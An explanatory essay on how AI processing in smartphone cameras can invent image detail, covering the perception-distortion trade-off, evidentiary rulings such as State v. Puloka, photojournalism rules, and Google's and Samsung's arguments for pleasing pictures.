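# Faithful records and pleasing pictures in AI smartphone photography

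## How a phone makes a picture and where it can invent detail

In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon until its craters disappeared, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The phone's photo showed crisp craters.

Smartphone photography relies on computation far more than film or most standalone cameras ever did. The image signal processor (ISP) is the phone hardware and software that turn raw sensor readings into the finished picture. For a long time, its steps mostly cleaned, combined and recoloured what the sensor had measured. Manufacturers have since added generative AI, which can put in detail that the sensor never measured. People disagree about how much this matters. Some treat a photograph as a record of what was in front of the lens, some want it to match their memory and please them, and some accept any alteration that its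 maker discloses. Knowing which steps can invent detail makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### From the lens to the finished file

A phone's thin body limits how much light its camera can collect. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical phone sensor at about 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 in a full-frame single-lens reflex camera, and estimates that the phone's small aperture admits roughly a hundredth of the light. Light arrives as separate photons, so when few arrive, their number varies randomly from pixel to pixel, and amplifying the weak signal also amplifies this variation. A small aperture also spreads each point of light by diffraction, and a slim body leaves little room for the long focal length that magnifies distant things. Hardware has improved since 2021. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced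 a main sensor for Google's phone that is 56% more sensitive to light than its predecessor, a large gain for one year but small relative to the hundredfold gap.

The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, each under a red, green or blue filter, so each pixel measures only one colour. The ISP first subtracts the small reading that the cells give even in darkness, fills in the pixels that the factory marked as defective, and brightens the corners, where less light falls. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the pixels around it, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photo are therefore estimates, and Delbracio and colleagues remark in a footnote that a naive consumer may be shocked that "2/3 of their image is made up". This means there is no untouched digital photograph against which to judge the rest. Still, the estimates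 rest on readings taken a pixel or so away in the same shot, so they can blur an edge or tint it wrongly, but they do not add new objects, such as a window on a blank wall.

Most phones also take several pictures for every one they keep. Multi-frame merging combines several quick exposures of one scene to reduce noise and gain detail. In HDR+, a method that Google built into its Nexus and Pixel phones, the camera takes between two and eight deliberately dark frames, selects one close to the press of the shutter as the base, and aligns the others to it. If nothing moves, averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of frames, so eight frames leave a little over a third of the noise of one. Things do move, and the software therefore compares the frames tile by tile. Where a tile differs from the base by more than noise would explain, the merge gives the other frame little weight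 and keeps the base. Poor alignment can leave ghosts along the edges of moving objects. (HDR+ merges the raw frames before demosaicing; the order of steps varies between manufacturers.)

The phone then removes noise from the merged picture, traditionally by averaging each pixel with similar pixels in the same picture. If the averaging is too strong, it removes fine texture along with the noise. In 2021, Delbracio and colleagues considered neural networks too computationally demanding for this on most phones and too prone to unrealistic artefacts. By 2026, neural ISPs were running in close to real time.

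The ISP next adjusts colour and tone, partly according to taste. It estimates the colour of the lighting and divides it out, then applies lookup tables that experts have tuned by eye. Some manufacturers sell the same camera with more vivid settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Delbracio and colleagues write that the goal for night scenes is often a pleasing image that conveys darkness, rather than exactly what a person standing there would see. Google's Night Sight mode took its deep shadows and strong colours from the way painters depict night. Phones were therefore making pictures to please before any generative model was involved, though these adjustments change how a scene looks without changing what is in it.

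Zoom puts the most strain on the hardware. The simplest digital zoom crops the picture and enlarges the crop, which adds no information. Wronski and Milanfar (2018), in *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3*, called it the "ugly duckling" of phone cameras. Google's Super Res Zoom uses the natural shake of the photographer's hand, which shifts each frame in a burst by a fraction of a pixel, so that together the frames sample points in the scene that any single frame misses. *Handheld Multi-Frame Super-Resolution*, the research behind the feature, describes how the software aligns and merges these frames into one image with red, green and blue at every pixel, which makes separate demosaicing unnecessary. The method needs alignment accurate to half a pixel or better. Delbracio and colleagues judged this accuracy difficult or impossible to achieve in dark scenes and at magnifications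 beyond about two.

Finally, the ISP converts the colours for ordinary screens, compresses the image (usually as a JPEG), and writes the time, place and exposure settings into the file.

### Recovered detail and supplied detail

Super-resolution means producing a larger or sharper image than the one captured, and software can draw the added detail from two different sources. According to *Deep Burst Super-Resolution* (Bhat, Danelljan and colleagues, 2021), methods that start from a single image can add fine detail only from what they have learned about images in general, while methods that start from a burst can combine signal from several slightly shifted frames. Detail worked out from light that the camera recorded in this shot is called recovered detail. Supplied detail comes from a model's prior, which is what the model has learned about how things usually look.

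The distinction concerns where a detail came from, not whether it is correct. A model that has learned from many photographs of brickwork may supply mortar lines exactly where the real wall has them, and a misaligned burst may yield a recovered edge that is wrong. The two sources can't always be cleanly separated. The network that Bhat and colleagues trained to merge bursts learned from example images, so its output draws on both those images and the captured frames. Manufacturers sometimes identify a point beyond which the phone relies more on generated detail. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* describes burst merging for zoom up to 30×, and beyond that a generative stage that adds "new, detail-rich pixels".

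Technical papers call invented detail "hallucinated", but they define the term differently. *Hallucination Score* (2025), from the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, reserves it mainly for content that a viewer would recognise as out of place, such as feathers on a stone, a distorted face or garbled lettering. It accepts invented texture that nobody would notice. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers any loss or alteration of what the true image shows and any addition that the true image does not support. The choice of definition matters to the argument about honesty because the first one permits false details that look right, which are the most likely to mislead.

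Invented detail tends to enter late in the ISP. According to Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, the early stages aim to recover the signal accurately and carry less risk, whereas digital zoom and the brightening of dark scenes come near the end and increasingly use generative models. Most of what these models add is harmless, such as sharper edges or livelier texture, but some of it is not. In the examples they collected, enlarging a number plate turned an R into an A and an M into an N, a portrait came out with a different gaze and differently shaped teeth, and brightening made a QR code unreadable, although a scanner could read it in the dark original. In a distant line of text, the word "mail" became "mall", and a second, closer photograph confirmed the original spelling.

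These cases show what the models can do, but not how often it happens on phones on sale. Masud and colleagues picked some of the text examples by hand. For their measurements, they ran published research models on public datasets, because outsiders can rarely obtain the intermediate images inside a manufacturer's ISP. The number plate is still a reason for caution, because its letters are sharp, evenly spaced and wrong, and nothing in the picture suggests an error.

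### Why sharper can mean less accurate

Whether a network produces blur or a sharp guess depends largely on how engineers train it. In the older approach, they shrink or degrade a photograph, have the network restore it, and penalise each pixel's difference from the original. When several originals could have produced the same degraded input, the network minimises its average penalty by producing their average, which is blurry even if each original is sharp. *Hallucination Score* calls this effect by its usual name, "regression to the mean". The newer approach adds a perceptual penalty, which compares images by learned features, or a generative one, which rewards output that passes for a real photograph. Diffusion models also avoid the blurry average. They remove noise step by step, guided here by the captured picture, to produce one plausible image out of the many possible ones.

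Real-ESRGAN, a widely used network, has one version trained for pixel accuracy and a second that was trained further to make its pictures look real. Masud and colleagues compared the two on the same inputs. In one portrait, the eyes came out brown in the first version and green in the second.

Suppose the true image is a patch of two pixels, equally likely to be (0, 1), dark then bright, or (1, 0), bright then dark. The sensor is too coarse to separate the pixels, so it records only their average, which is 0.5 in both cases. The software must then produce two pixels from that one number.

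It can return (0.5, 0.5), which is flat grey. Each pixel is then off by 0.5 whatever the truth was, so the mean squared error is 0.25, the lowest any method can achieve here. Or it can pick one of the two sharp patches at random. The error is 0 when the pick is right and 1 when it is wrong, because both pixels are then off by 1. Each happens half the time, so the average error is 0.5, double that of flat grey, even though every patch it returns looks like a real one.

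Checking the answer against the capture does not help, because grey, (0, 1) and (1, 0) all average to 0.5. The grey patch has low error but is never the true patch, while the guess is exactly right half the time. The arithmetic does not settle which is better. Someone who wants a record has reason to prefer the grey, since its blur at least shows that detail is missing, while someone who wants a good picture has reason to prefer the guess.

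Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict is general. They defined distortion as the average dissimilarity between the restored image and the true one. They defined perceptual quality without reference to the true image, as how hard it is for the best possible judge to tell the restored images, as a group, from natural ones. At perfect quality, the judge does no better than chance. Judging the images as a group matters because software that always answered (0, 1) would return a realistic patch every time, and only a judge who saw many of its outputs would notice that (1, 0) never appeared.

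Blau and Michaeli's theorem states that once a method is as good as the problem allows, it can reduce distortion only by becoming less realistic, and become more realistic only by increasing distortion. This holds for every measure of distortion, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture the meaning of an image. They also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable squared error. Drawing at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probability, gives exactly twice that error. When they plotted 16 super-resolution methods by error and realism, no method was good at both.

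The theorem applies only where the capture leaves more than one possible original. A longer lens, more light or more frames narrow the range of possibilities, so realism adds less error. The added error is also often below the theorem's upper limit. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found that the full factor of two is needed when the capture fixes one part of the signal exactly and reveals nothing about the rest. The two-pixel patch is an example, because the sensor records the exact average of the two pixels but nothing about their difference. Freirich and colleagues expect the increase to be smaller in most practical cases.

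Freirich and colleagues also worked out the exact shape of the trade-off for squared error:

D(P) = Dmin + (Pmax − P)²

P is the permitted distance between the restored images, taken as a group, and real ones. Pmax is that distance for the most accurate method, Dmin is that method's error, and the formula holds for P between 0 and Pmax. The best compromises are weighted averages of the two extremes. The midpoint between grey and a random sharp patch is (0.25, 0.75) or its mirror image, with an error of 0.3125. Going halfway to full realism therefore adds only a quarter of the extra error, and the second half adds the other three quarters.

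Engineers can now choose a point on this curve after training. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) built a single model with one control that adjusts the output from blurry but accurate to sharp but less accurate. They proved that the model follows the best possible curve for a simple class of signals, and it behaved similarly on small images of faces and animals. The sharpness of a phone's zoom is therefore to some extent a setting that the manufacturer chooses. The same choice can arise again when the phone compresses the picture to save it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) extends the trade-off to compression, where the number of bits is a third quantity to balance.

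In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) studied how unpredictable the errors become, whereas the earlier theorems concern their size. They measured the spread of possible errors with entropy power, a quantity from information theory, and proved that perfect realism makes it at least twice the uncertainty that the capture itself leaves behind. This "at least" does not contradict Blau and Michaeli's "at most", because the two results measure different things and Cohen and colleagues require realism for each separate capture, which is a stricter condition. Their result may be more relevant to a viewer, because it means that as restored images look more real, it gets harder to say where they are likely to be wrong.

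None of these averages measures how much an error changes the meaning of a picture. Turning "mail" into "mall" changes the word but only a handful of pixels. Ryou and colleagues tested how often the usual scores miss such changes. They asked 200 people to compare 540 images, enlarged by six generative methods, with the true originals and to rate how much of each had been invented or altered, ignoring differences in sharpness. The standard measures of similarity and quality correlated only weakly with these ratings, at about 0.3 at best, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one example, a common accuracy measure gave a better score to a version in which a building had become a rock formation. In the researchers' own method, a vision-language model writes questions and answers about each image, and the method then checks whether the answers still hold for the other. Its correlation with the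 ratings was about 0.6. However, it needs the true image for comparison, which a phone photographing something far away does not have.

### Three kinds of intervention

Generative zoom is only one way a phone can depart from what its camera captured, and the objections to it do not apply in the same way to the others. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* lists an example of each kind.

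Enhancement at capture, such as zoom that uses a diffusion model or AI brightening of night scenes, happens inside the ISP before the owner sees a finished picture. The trade-off between accuracy and realism applies directly because the software is estimating a scene that really was in front of the lens. The owner may never learn that a model supplied part of the picture, and usually has no less processed version to compare it with, though Masud and colleagues propose storing enough data in the file to reconstruct one.

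A composite is one picture assembled from parts of several real exposures. Google's Auto Best Take analyses up to 150 frames of a group and, if no single frame shows everyone at their best, blends several into one picture. Ordinary multi-frame merging also combines exposures, but it aligns them to a base frame and discards what does not match, so as to show a single moment more clearly. A composite is meant to keep those differences, so the group never looked that way at any one instant, even if each face consists entirely of recovered detail.

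Owners can also edit a picture after it is finished. On the Pixel 10, they can type a request to remove a reflection or "add clouds to the sky". Erasing an object requires inpainting, which fills the gap with invented content that fits the surroundings. The software may not be estimating what was really there, since an owner who adds clouds knows that the sky was clear. These edits are most likely to mislead other people, or the same owner some years later.

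## The case for the photograph as a record

In September 2024 the technology site The Verge asked Jon McCormack, Apple's vice-president of camera software engineering, about Google's view that its phones capture memories instead of photos. McCormack answered that a photograph is "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened". *Apple and Google disagree on what a photo is* (Android Authority, 2024) reprints his statement, in which the examples range from a fancy cup of coffee to a child's first steps and a parent's last breath. The last example shows the view's appeal, because someone who photographs a dying parent wants a record of that hour, and a more attractive picture of something that never happened would not replace it.

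MacStories' *Apple's Definition of a "Photo"* welcomed the statement as "a great baseline", but raised the question of how far Apple would stretch it to fit its own editing tools. *What Is a Photo?*, a blog post, pointed out that McCormack's definition requires a photo to celebrate something that happened, but doesn't require the scene in the picture to have happened. A picture made with Google's tool for joining two people from separate shots would meet the definition, because the two really were there together. So would a painting of a wedding. To be a record, a photograph needs a closer tie between its content and the event than McCormack's definition requires.

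### What news organisations forbid

The Associated Press, a news agency, does not let its journalists use generative AI to add anything to a picture or take anything out. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* (2023) presents this as following from an existing rule: "we do not alter any elements of our photos, video or audio". The agency has since allowed some experiments with generative AI in other work. In one, described in America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, a model translates stories into Spanish and a journalist edits the result.

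World Press Photo, a non-profit that runs a leading photojournalism contest, has more detailed rules. *Prestigious photo contest answers 'what is a photo?'* (Weatherbed, 2026) quotes its definition: a photograph "captures light on a sensor or film" and is "a record of a physical moment". For the 2026 contest, World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* forbids adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects within the frame. Photographers may crop and remove sensor dust, but they may not remove a shadow, a spot of reflected light or a mark on someone's body, as some entrants in earlier contests did.

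World Press Photo automatically disqualifies entries that use generative fill, and its *Frequently asked questions* repeats the ban for the 2027 contest. The contest allows AI noise reduction and automatic colour adjustment within limits set by the organisers and the jury, provided that the tool adds no new information and removes none that the camera captured. AI enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI break the rules because they add information to enlarge and sharpen the image. These rules roughly match the distinction between recovered and supplied detail.

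The line is harder to apply to phone pictures. Entrants may submit those taken in the standard shooting mode, but not in HDR, portrait or panorama mode. *World Photo*, a photographer's commentary, objects that these limits exclude a fair amount of ordinary, honest photography, though it accepts that the contest aims to protect trust. Most phones also merge several exposures in their standard mode, so a contest that accepts only single frames may still be admitting the merged images it prohibits.

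Enforcement requires something to compare the entry with. According to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, the contest began requiring original camera files in 2014 from every photographer who reached the second-to-last round.

### Would the picture have been different?

The philosopher Kendall Walton offered an explanation of what such rules protect. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), he argued that photographs are transparent, so that when we look at old family photographs "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". Cohen and Meskin, in *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs*, set out two of the grounds for this claim. First, a photograph depends on its scene. If your ancestor had been smiling rather than frowning, the photograph would have looked different. Second, this dependence holds whatever the photographer believes. A painter who wrongly believed that the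 ancestor was smiling would paint a smile, but a photographer with the same belief would still record the frown.

This gives us a usable test: whether the picture would have been different if the scene had been different, whatever the photographer believed. The Reddit user who blurred an image of the moon on a computer screen in effect ran this test, by changing the scene and checking whether the phone's picture changed too.

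The test is too easy to pass when applied to a whole picture, because almost any change in a scene will alter something in even a heavily edited photo. It works better on one feature at a time, such as whether the picture would show a different word if the distant sign had read "mall" instead of "mail". In the two-pixel patch described earlier, swapping the dark and bright pixels would not change the sensor's reading, so a sharp guess depends on the scene for its overall brightness but not for its pattern.

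A detail can fail the test and still be correct. For example, a model may guess the mortar lines on a blurred brick wall correctly, but it would have drawn the same lines if the bricks had run differently. The philosopher Abell makes a similar point about drawing. A careful drawing of a mountain depends on that mountain, whereas one made from a stock formula for mountains need not. A model's prior resembles such a formula but is more flexible, because the captured pixels affect what it produces. An AI-processed photo therefore often depends only partly on the scene.

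Walton's second condition, independence from belief, is less useful for identifying records once a machine makes the picture. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out that when a user asks an image generator for a particular person, the resemblance does not depend on the user's beliefs about that person. Yet there was no scene in front of a lens. Independence from belief is therefore not enough to make a picture a record, and the case must rest mainly on the picture's dependence on a particular scene.

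The test still holds if we reject Walton's boldest claim, that we literally see people in photographs. Cohen and Meskin deny that claim in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*. Ordinary sight tells you where a thing is in relation to your body, but a photograph of a dog doesn't tell you which way to turn to find it. They think photographs are valuable because they carry information about how things looked. A photograph has to vary with its scene to do that, even if we don't literally see the scene through it.

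Most of what people know comes from testimony, or what others tell them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2019) argues that society benefits from audio and video recordings because they regulate testimony, "sometimes bluntly but more often subtly". A recording can expose a false account, and the possibility that one exists gives people a reason to be careful about what they say. *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains that recordings must be independent of testimony to serve this purpose. If viewers had to take the camera operator's word for what a video shows, they could no longer use the video to check anyone's word.

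Rini worries about deliberate fakery, but detail that AI adds to a photo can do similar damage even when nobody is lying. Suppose a witness truthfully reports that a number plate contained an R, but a bystander's phone has turned the R into an A, as one research model did. The photo now counts against the witness, and the bystander will honestly vouch for it.

### AI-enhanced video in a murder trial

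In 2024, a Washington State court had to decide whether a jury could see AI-enhanced video. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a bystander's ten-second phone video was already in evidence, and the defence wanted to add an enhanced version. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* reports that the defence expected it to show Puloka trying to calm the situation before firing in self-defence.

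The defence expert was a film-maker without forensic training. The expert had processed the blurred footage with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that uses machine learning to enlarge and sharpen video, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro, an editing program. According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the expert did not know which videos Topaz's model had learned from or whether it was generative.

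Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the prosecution that the program had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold and had changed the shapes and colours of objects. It had also removed traces that analysts use. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as predictions from neighbouring frames, and Fredericks said analysts could not tell which were which in the enhanced version. He contrasted the program with older ways of enlarging an image. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies the closest recorded pixel, while bilinear and bicubic enlargement use a fixed formula to calculate each new pixel from those around it. Another analyst can repeat any of these methods and get the same result.

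Resch, who writes for defence lawyers, advises them to stress in cross-examination that the software created roughly 15 pixels for every one the camera recorded. This point is weaker than it sounds, because bicubic enlargement by the same factor also creates 15 new pixels for each original. The better argument is that bicubic enlargement applies a fixed formula to the recorded pixels alone, whereas a trained model also draws on other people's videos, and nobody in the courtroom could say which videos it used.

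On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. The Frye test, named after a 1923 case, requires a party that relies on a new scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The judge took that community to be forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and found that they had not reviewed the technique, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. The judge also wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". Gizmodo also quotes a concern that admitting it could cause "a time-consuming trial within a trial". The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that approved generative enhancement as trial evidence.

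The ruling has limited significance. It comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. The defence had also offered no validation tests or scientific publications to support forensic use. A program with known error rates and repeatable results might pass the Frye test even if some of its detail came from a prior. Only the remark about integrity clearly expresses the idea that a picture must depend on its scene.

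Resch finds a firmer basis for that idea in the federal rules, which generally let a duplicate stand in for an original if it "accurately reproduces the original". Resch argues that a brightened copy can meet this definition, but that a generative enlargement is a reconstruction, and that whoever offers it must prove the method is reliable.

The judge in Puloka also had an unenhanced file available. A phone's ISP had already processed that file, but it could still serve as the original because the dispute was about what someone did to it afterwards. If the disputed detail comes from the ISP itself, a court can prefer an earlier version only if the phone has kept one, as Apple's Reference Image feature does.

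### Rules for machine-processed evidence

Federal rule-makers have since studied AI evidence without adopting a rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would be expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but would accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances.

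The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft until it had consulted technical experts. Its parent committee also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect.

A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. A party that calls an item fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply to authenticity. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts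 May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). By November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

Canada has chosen guidance over new rules. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council's advice, which does not bind judges, addresses both the danger that a court accepts a fake as genuine and the danger that a party discredits genuine evidence by calling it fake. In one case the guidance cites, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

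None of this fits an ordinary phone picture very well. Rule 707 covers output that resembles an expert's opinion, which a snapshot usually does not. Rule 901(c) covers fabrication "in whole or in part" by generative AI, but lawyers could argue over whether a phone that redraws a number plate has fabricated anything. A related difficulty, described in the note to the draft, is that a witness with knowledge of an item may sincerely but wrongly believe it is genuine.

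### Framing, staging and the darkroom

The most sweeping objection is that no photograph was ever a plain record. Patrick Chomet of Samsung raised it after the dispute over the company's moon photos, arguing that sensors, autofocus and AI zoom all intervene and that "there is no such thing as a real picture". PetaPixel's *Yes, Mr. Samsung Exec, There is Such a Thing as a 'Real' Photo* called this "demonstrably false" and contrasted light striking a sensor with software that synthesises elements that were never there. The dependence test makes this reply more precise. Autofocus changes which parts of a scene come out sharp, but what appears in those parts still varies with the scene. That may not be true of AI zoom, and the two are not equivalent merely because both involve processing.

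Photography has also always involved choosing what to leave out. World Press Photo conceded in 2023 that photographers decide where to point the camera, how to frame the subject and which pictures to publish, and that people can stage events. A tight frame can make a small crowd look large. Still, each face in that frame belongs to someone who stood in front of the lens, and a wider picture by a second photographer can correct the impression without contradicting anything in the first.

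Staging is a harder case, and the standard example is Roger Fenton, whom McCormack named as an early stylist. In 1855, during the Crimean War, Fenton took two photographs of the same road, one with cannonballs scattered across it and one with the road clear and the balls in the ditch beside it. Many people believe that Fenton or his assistants moved the balls onto the road for effect. If so, the picture misleads viewers about how the balls got there, but it still passes the test, because it would have shown a clear road if the road had been clear. The two photographs also provide evidence about the staging. The film-maker Errol Morris had them compared, and small stones that had shifted downhill between the exposures indicated that the clear road came first. Nobody could have drawn that conclusion if Fenton had painted the cannonballs in or a model had supplied the stones.

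World Press Photo therefore treats staging as a separate offence. Its code forbids photographers to mislead by arranging events, and requires captions to disclose posed portraits and re-enactments. Under these rules, the deception lies in what the photographer did and told the audience, and the picture is still a reliable record of the arranged scene.

Only some darkroom edits break a photograph's dependence on the scene. A brightened face still depends on the sitter, but painting over part of a print cuts the dependence there, as Abell notes. Removing Stalin's rivals from official photographs did the same. People have long broken the standard with such alterations, but that is no reason to give it up. The test also accounts for a World Press Photo rule that might look like a matter of taste. Photographers may darken a picture, but not so far that they obscure information. If a figure vanishes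 into black, the picture no longer depends on whether anyone stood there.

The reply is weaker when applied to cropping. Under the record view, a photographer may crop out a bystander at the side but may not erase one in the middle, even though viewers of either picture may believe that the subject was alone. Defenders of the record view can point out that inpainting adds background the camera never captured, while cropping adds nothing. That difference matters to someone examining the background, but much less to someone who only wants to know who was there.

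The dependence test also doesn't measure how badly a picture misleads. A photograph of a staged embrace between two people who detest each other passes completely. Invented texture on a distant lawn fails, even though it deceives nobody about anything they care about. The test is most useful where someone may later rely on a detail that seemed unimportant at the time, as a court or a historian might, but most people who photograph a lawn don't have such a use in mind.

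## The case for pictures that match memory and please their owner

Few phone photographs reach a court or a news desk. In January 2022, the polling company YouGov surveyed people in China, the United States, Europe and India for DXOMARK, a company that tests phone cameras, and found that they mostly use their phones to photograph friends, family, children and pets. The survey doesn't show how many of those pictures stay private, but people plainly take many of them as keepsakes. If a father brightens his daughter's face, or removes a stranger from the beach behind her, it is hard to name anyone he has wronged. Like a diary, the picture belongs to him and may record how the day felt.

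Managers at Google and Samsung have defended AI photography. Google's argument is that a picture should match what its owner remembers, and Samsung's is that no picture was ever real. The two arguments are stronger together, because if every camera interprets its scene, the owner's memory seems a reasonable guide for that interpretation.

### Google's appeal to memory

Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, told Wired in August 2024 that some edits help people create a moment that is "authentic to your memory and to the greater context", though perhaps not to a particular millisecond. Slashdot's *Apple and Google Diverge on Photography Philosophy* presented the remark alongside McCormack's statement for Apple.

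Reynolds had given Wong a fuller version that spring, in *“Beyond Physics.” How Google Pushes Phone Photography Past Its Limits*. "Your memories are your reality", Reynolds said, and people would call a photo unreal if it clashed with their memory. With the Pixel 6, released in 2021, Google began to move from cleaning up images towards recreating memories, according to Reynolds. Reynolds said that a phone that only imitates an older camera will faithfully capture "the moment in time that no one wanted", such as when somebody in the group blinked, and that Google would rather produce the moment "that you wanted and remembered and was real".

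Those three conditions can conflict. A mother may want a picture of both her children smiling, remember that they quarrelled all afternoon, and have a burst of frames in which only one of them ever smiles. Reynolds's formula includes no rule that she or the phone could use to decide which condition to drop.

Michael Specht, another Pixel camera manager, separated some of these aims in an interview for Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google*. When a camera renders a moving subject in low light with noise and blur, Specht said, "That's not how I saw it with my eyes." AI can bring the picture closer to what the photographer saw. Editing tools such as Magic Eraser, which deletes passers-by, let people show how they experienced a scene and what they felt. Specht called replacing the sky "a creative decision" and did not claim that the result matches what the photographer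 saw or felt. Specht therefore justified the first kind of edit by eyesight, the second by feeling and the third by taste, and only the first justification can be checked against the actual scene.

It is hard for a camera to match its owner's memory. When the shutter closes, the owner has barely formed a memory of the event, and the phone has no access to it. Software that acts at that moment can only be designed around what people generally like or recall. Reynolds partly accepted this, telling Wong that Google was putting more into its editing tools because people want "to press the button themselves afterward".

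A photo that has to match its owner's memory can't correct that memory. One commenter on the Slashdot article takes photos so that "my natural intelligence doesn't modify the memory". Another was delighted that a Pixel produces a group portrait with everyone's eyes open, even if there was no such moment, and said this is what they want from a phone camera. Both are describing family snapshots, so knowing that a picture is for private use isn't enough to tell whether it should be faithful or pleasing.

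### Where the literal picture looks wrong

Specht's point about eyesight is well supported for colour. Daylight, candles and street lamps all tint a scene. The eye compensates, but not completely, so a candlelit room still looks warm to the people in it. The ISP also compensates, through white balance. A photographer can measure the colour of the light properly by placing a chart with grey patches in the scene and reading the tint from them.

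Afifi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, did this for 3,224 pictures taken with a Samsung phone. The photographer who took them then reset the white balance by eye to make each scene look natural, attractive and true to what the photographer had seen. Twenty people compared the two versions and picked the photographer's as more natural in 71.95% of trials. The instructions mixed accuracy with beauty, and there is no sign that the judges had seen the original scenes, so we can't tell from the result how much of the preference came from accuracy and how much from beauty. Even so, the eye's incomplete adjustment to the light is an independent reason to think that a perfectly neutral picture of a sunset doesn't match what anyone standing there saw.

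The Samsung researchers mainly wanted to automate the choice. Their small neural network takes in the time and location as well as the colours in the image, because daylight has a different colour at noon than at dusk. This prior knowledge about the world makes the network's estimate of the light more accurate.

Night modes only partly support Specht. They grew out of a technique for merging several frames, which X, the research lab where Google developed it, dates to the Glass headset in 2013. People on a dim street don't see the coloured speckle that a noisy sensor produces, so removing it brings the picture closer to their experience. But human colour vision fades in very low light, and Night Sight can show vivid colours that nobody there saw. Reynolds praised its "vibrant colors" but justified them differently, arguing that a manufacturer only dares to saturate colours if it is confident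 they are correct. Correct here presumably means the red a jacket has in good light, not how the jacket looked in the dark.

Skin is harder still to judge, because people have a firm idea of how it should look. Colour scientists use the term "memory color" for the colour people expect a familiar thing to have, which is usually more saturated than the real one. For *Image Quality Factors Influencing Selfie Preference*, Han and Kwak (2026) had 20 Koreans in their twenties take selfies with four phones, one of them in two colour modes, under three kinds of lighting. Each participant then rated their own 15 pictures. The pictures they liked were mostly the ones whose skin colour they rated as natural, while contrast mattered much less. Yet the phones generally made skin brighter and more saturated than it is in datasets of measured skin colours, so participants seem to have judged naturalness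 against a remembered colour. The evidence is indirect, because Han and Kwak did not compare the selfies with measurements of the participants' own faces. Samsung's mobile division paid for the study.

Phone portraits of people with darker skin have often been neither accurate nor pleasing. DXOMARK's *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering study*, from 2023, found that satisfaction with portraits fell as the subject's skin got darker, whoever was judging, partly because faces were underexposed and the white balance was wrong. Google's Real Tone feature is meant to correct such errors, and Reynolds described it to Wong as being about "a real view". Wong saw some irony in Google working on a real view of skin while promoting tools that alter reality to fit a memory. There is a gap in Google's argument here. If a phone makes a dark-skinned person look grey, people object that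 the person doesn't look like that, and the objection would hold even if the phone's owner had come to remember them that way.

White balance multiplies each colour channel by a single number across the picture, so every object in it still depends on the scene. Erasing a stranger from a beach photo is different, because the photographer's eyes would have registered the stranger. A defender of the eraser could answer that people also miss things they aren't attending to, and that a father watching his daughter may well not have noticed the person behind her. That would justify the edit only as a picture of what he noticed, a narrower claim than Specht's about what he saw.

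### Samsung's claim that no picture is real

Patrick Chomet, then Samsung's head of customer experience, made the remark about real pictures in January 2024, while defending Generative Edit, a new tool that erases and moves objects. His full comments, in TechRadar's *‘There is no such thing as a real picture’*, are more careful than the headline. He said "there is no real picture, full stop", but then immediately called authenticity very important and described two intentions that customers have.

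One aim in taking pictures is to capture a moment as accurately and completely as possible. Samsung uses a lot of AI processing for this, which Chomet said stays true to the user's intention even when it removes shadows and reflections. The other aim is to make something new, as people do with Instagram filters. Chomet expected generative AI to speed this up enormously, and saw "a big customer need to distinguish between the real and the new". For that reason, Generative Edit adds a watermark and changes the file's metadata.

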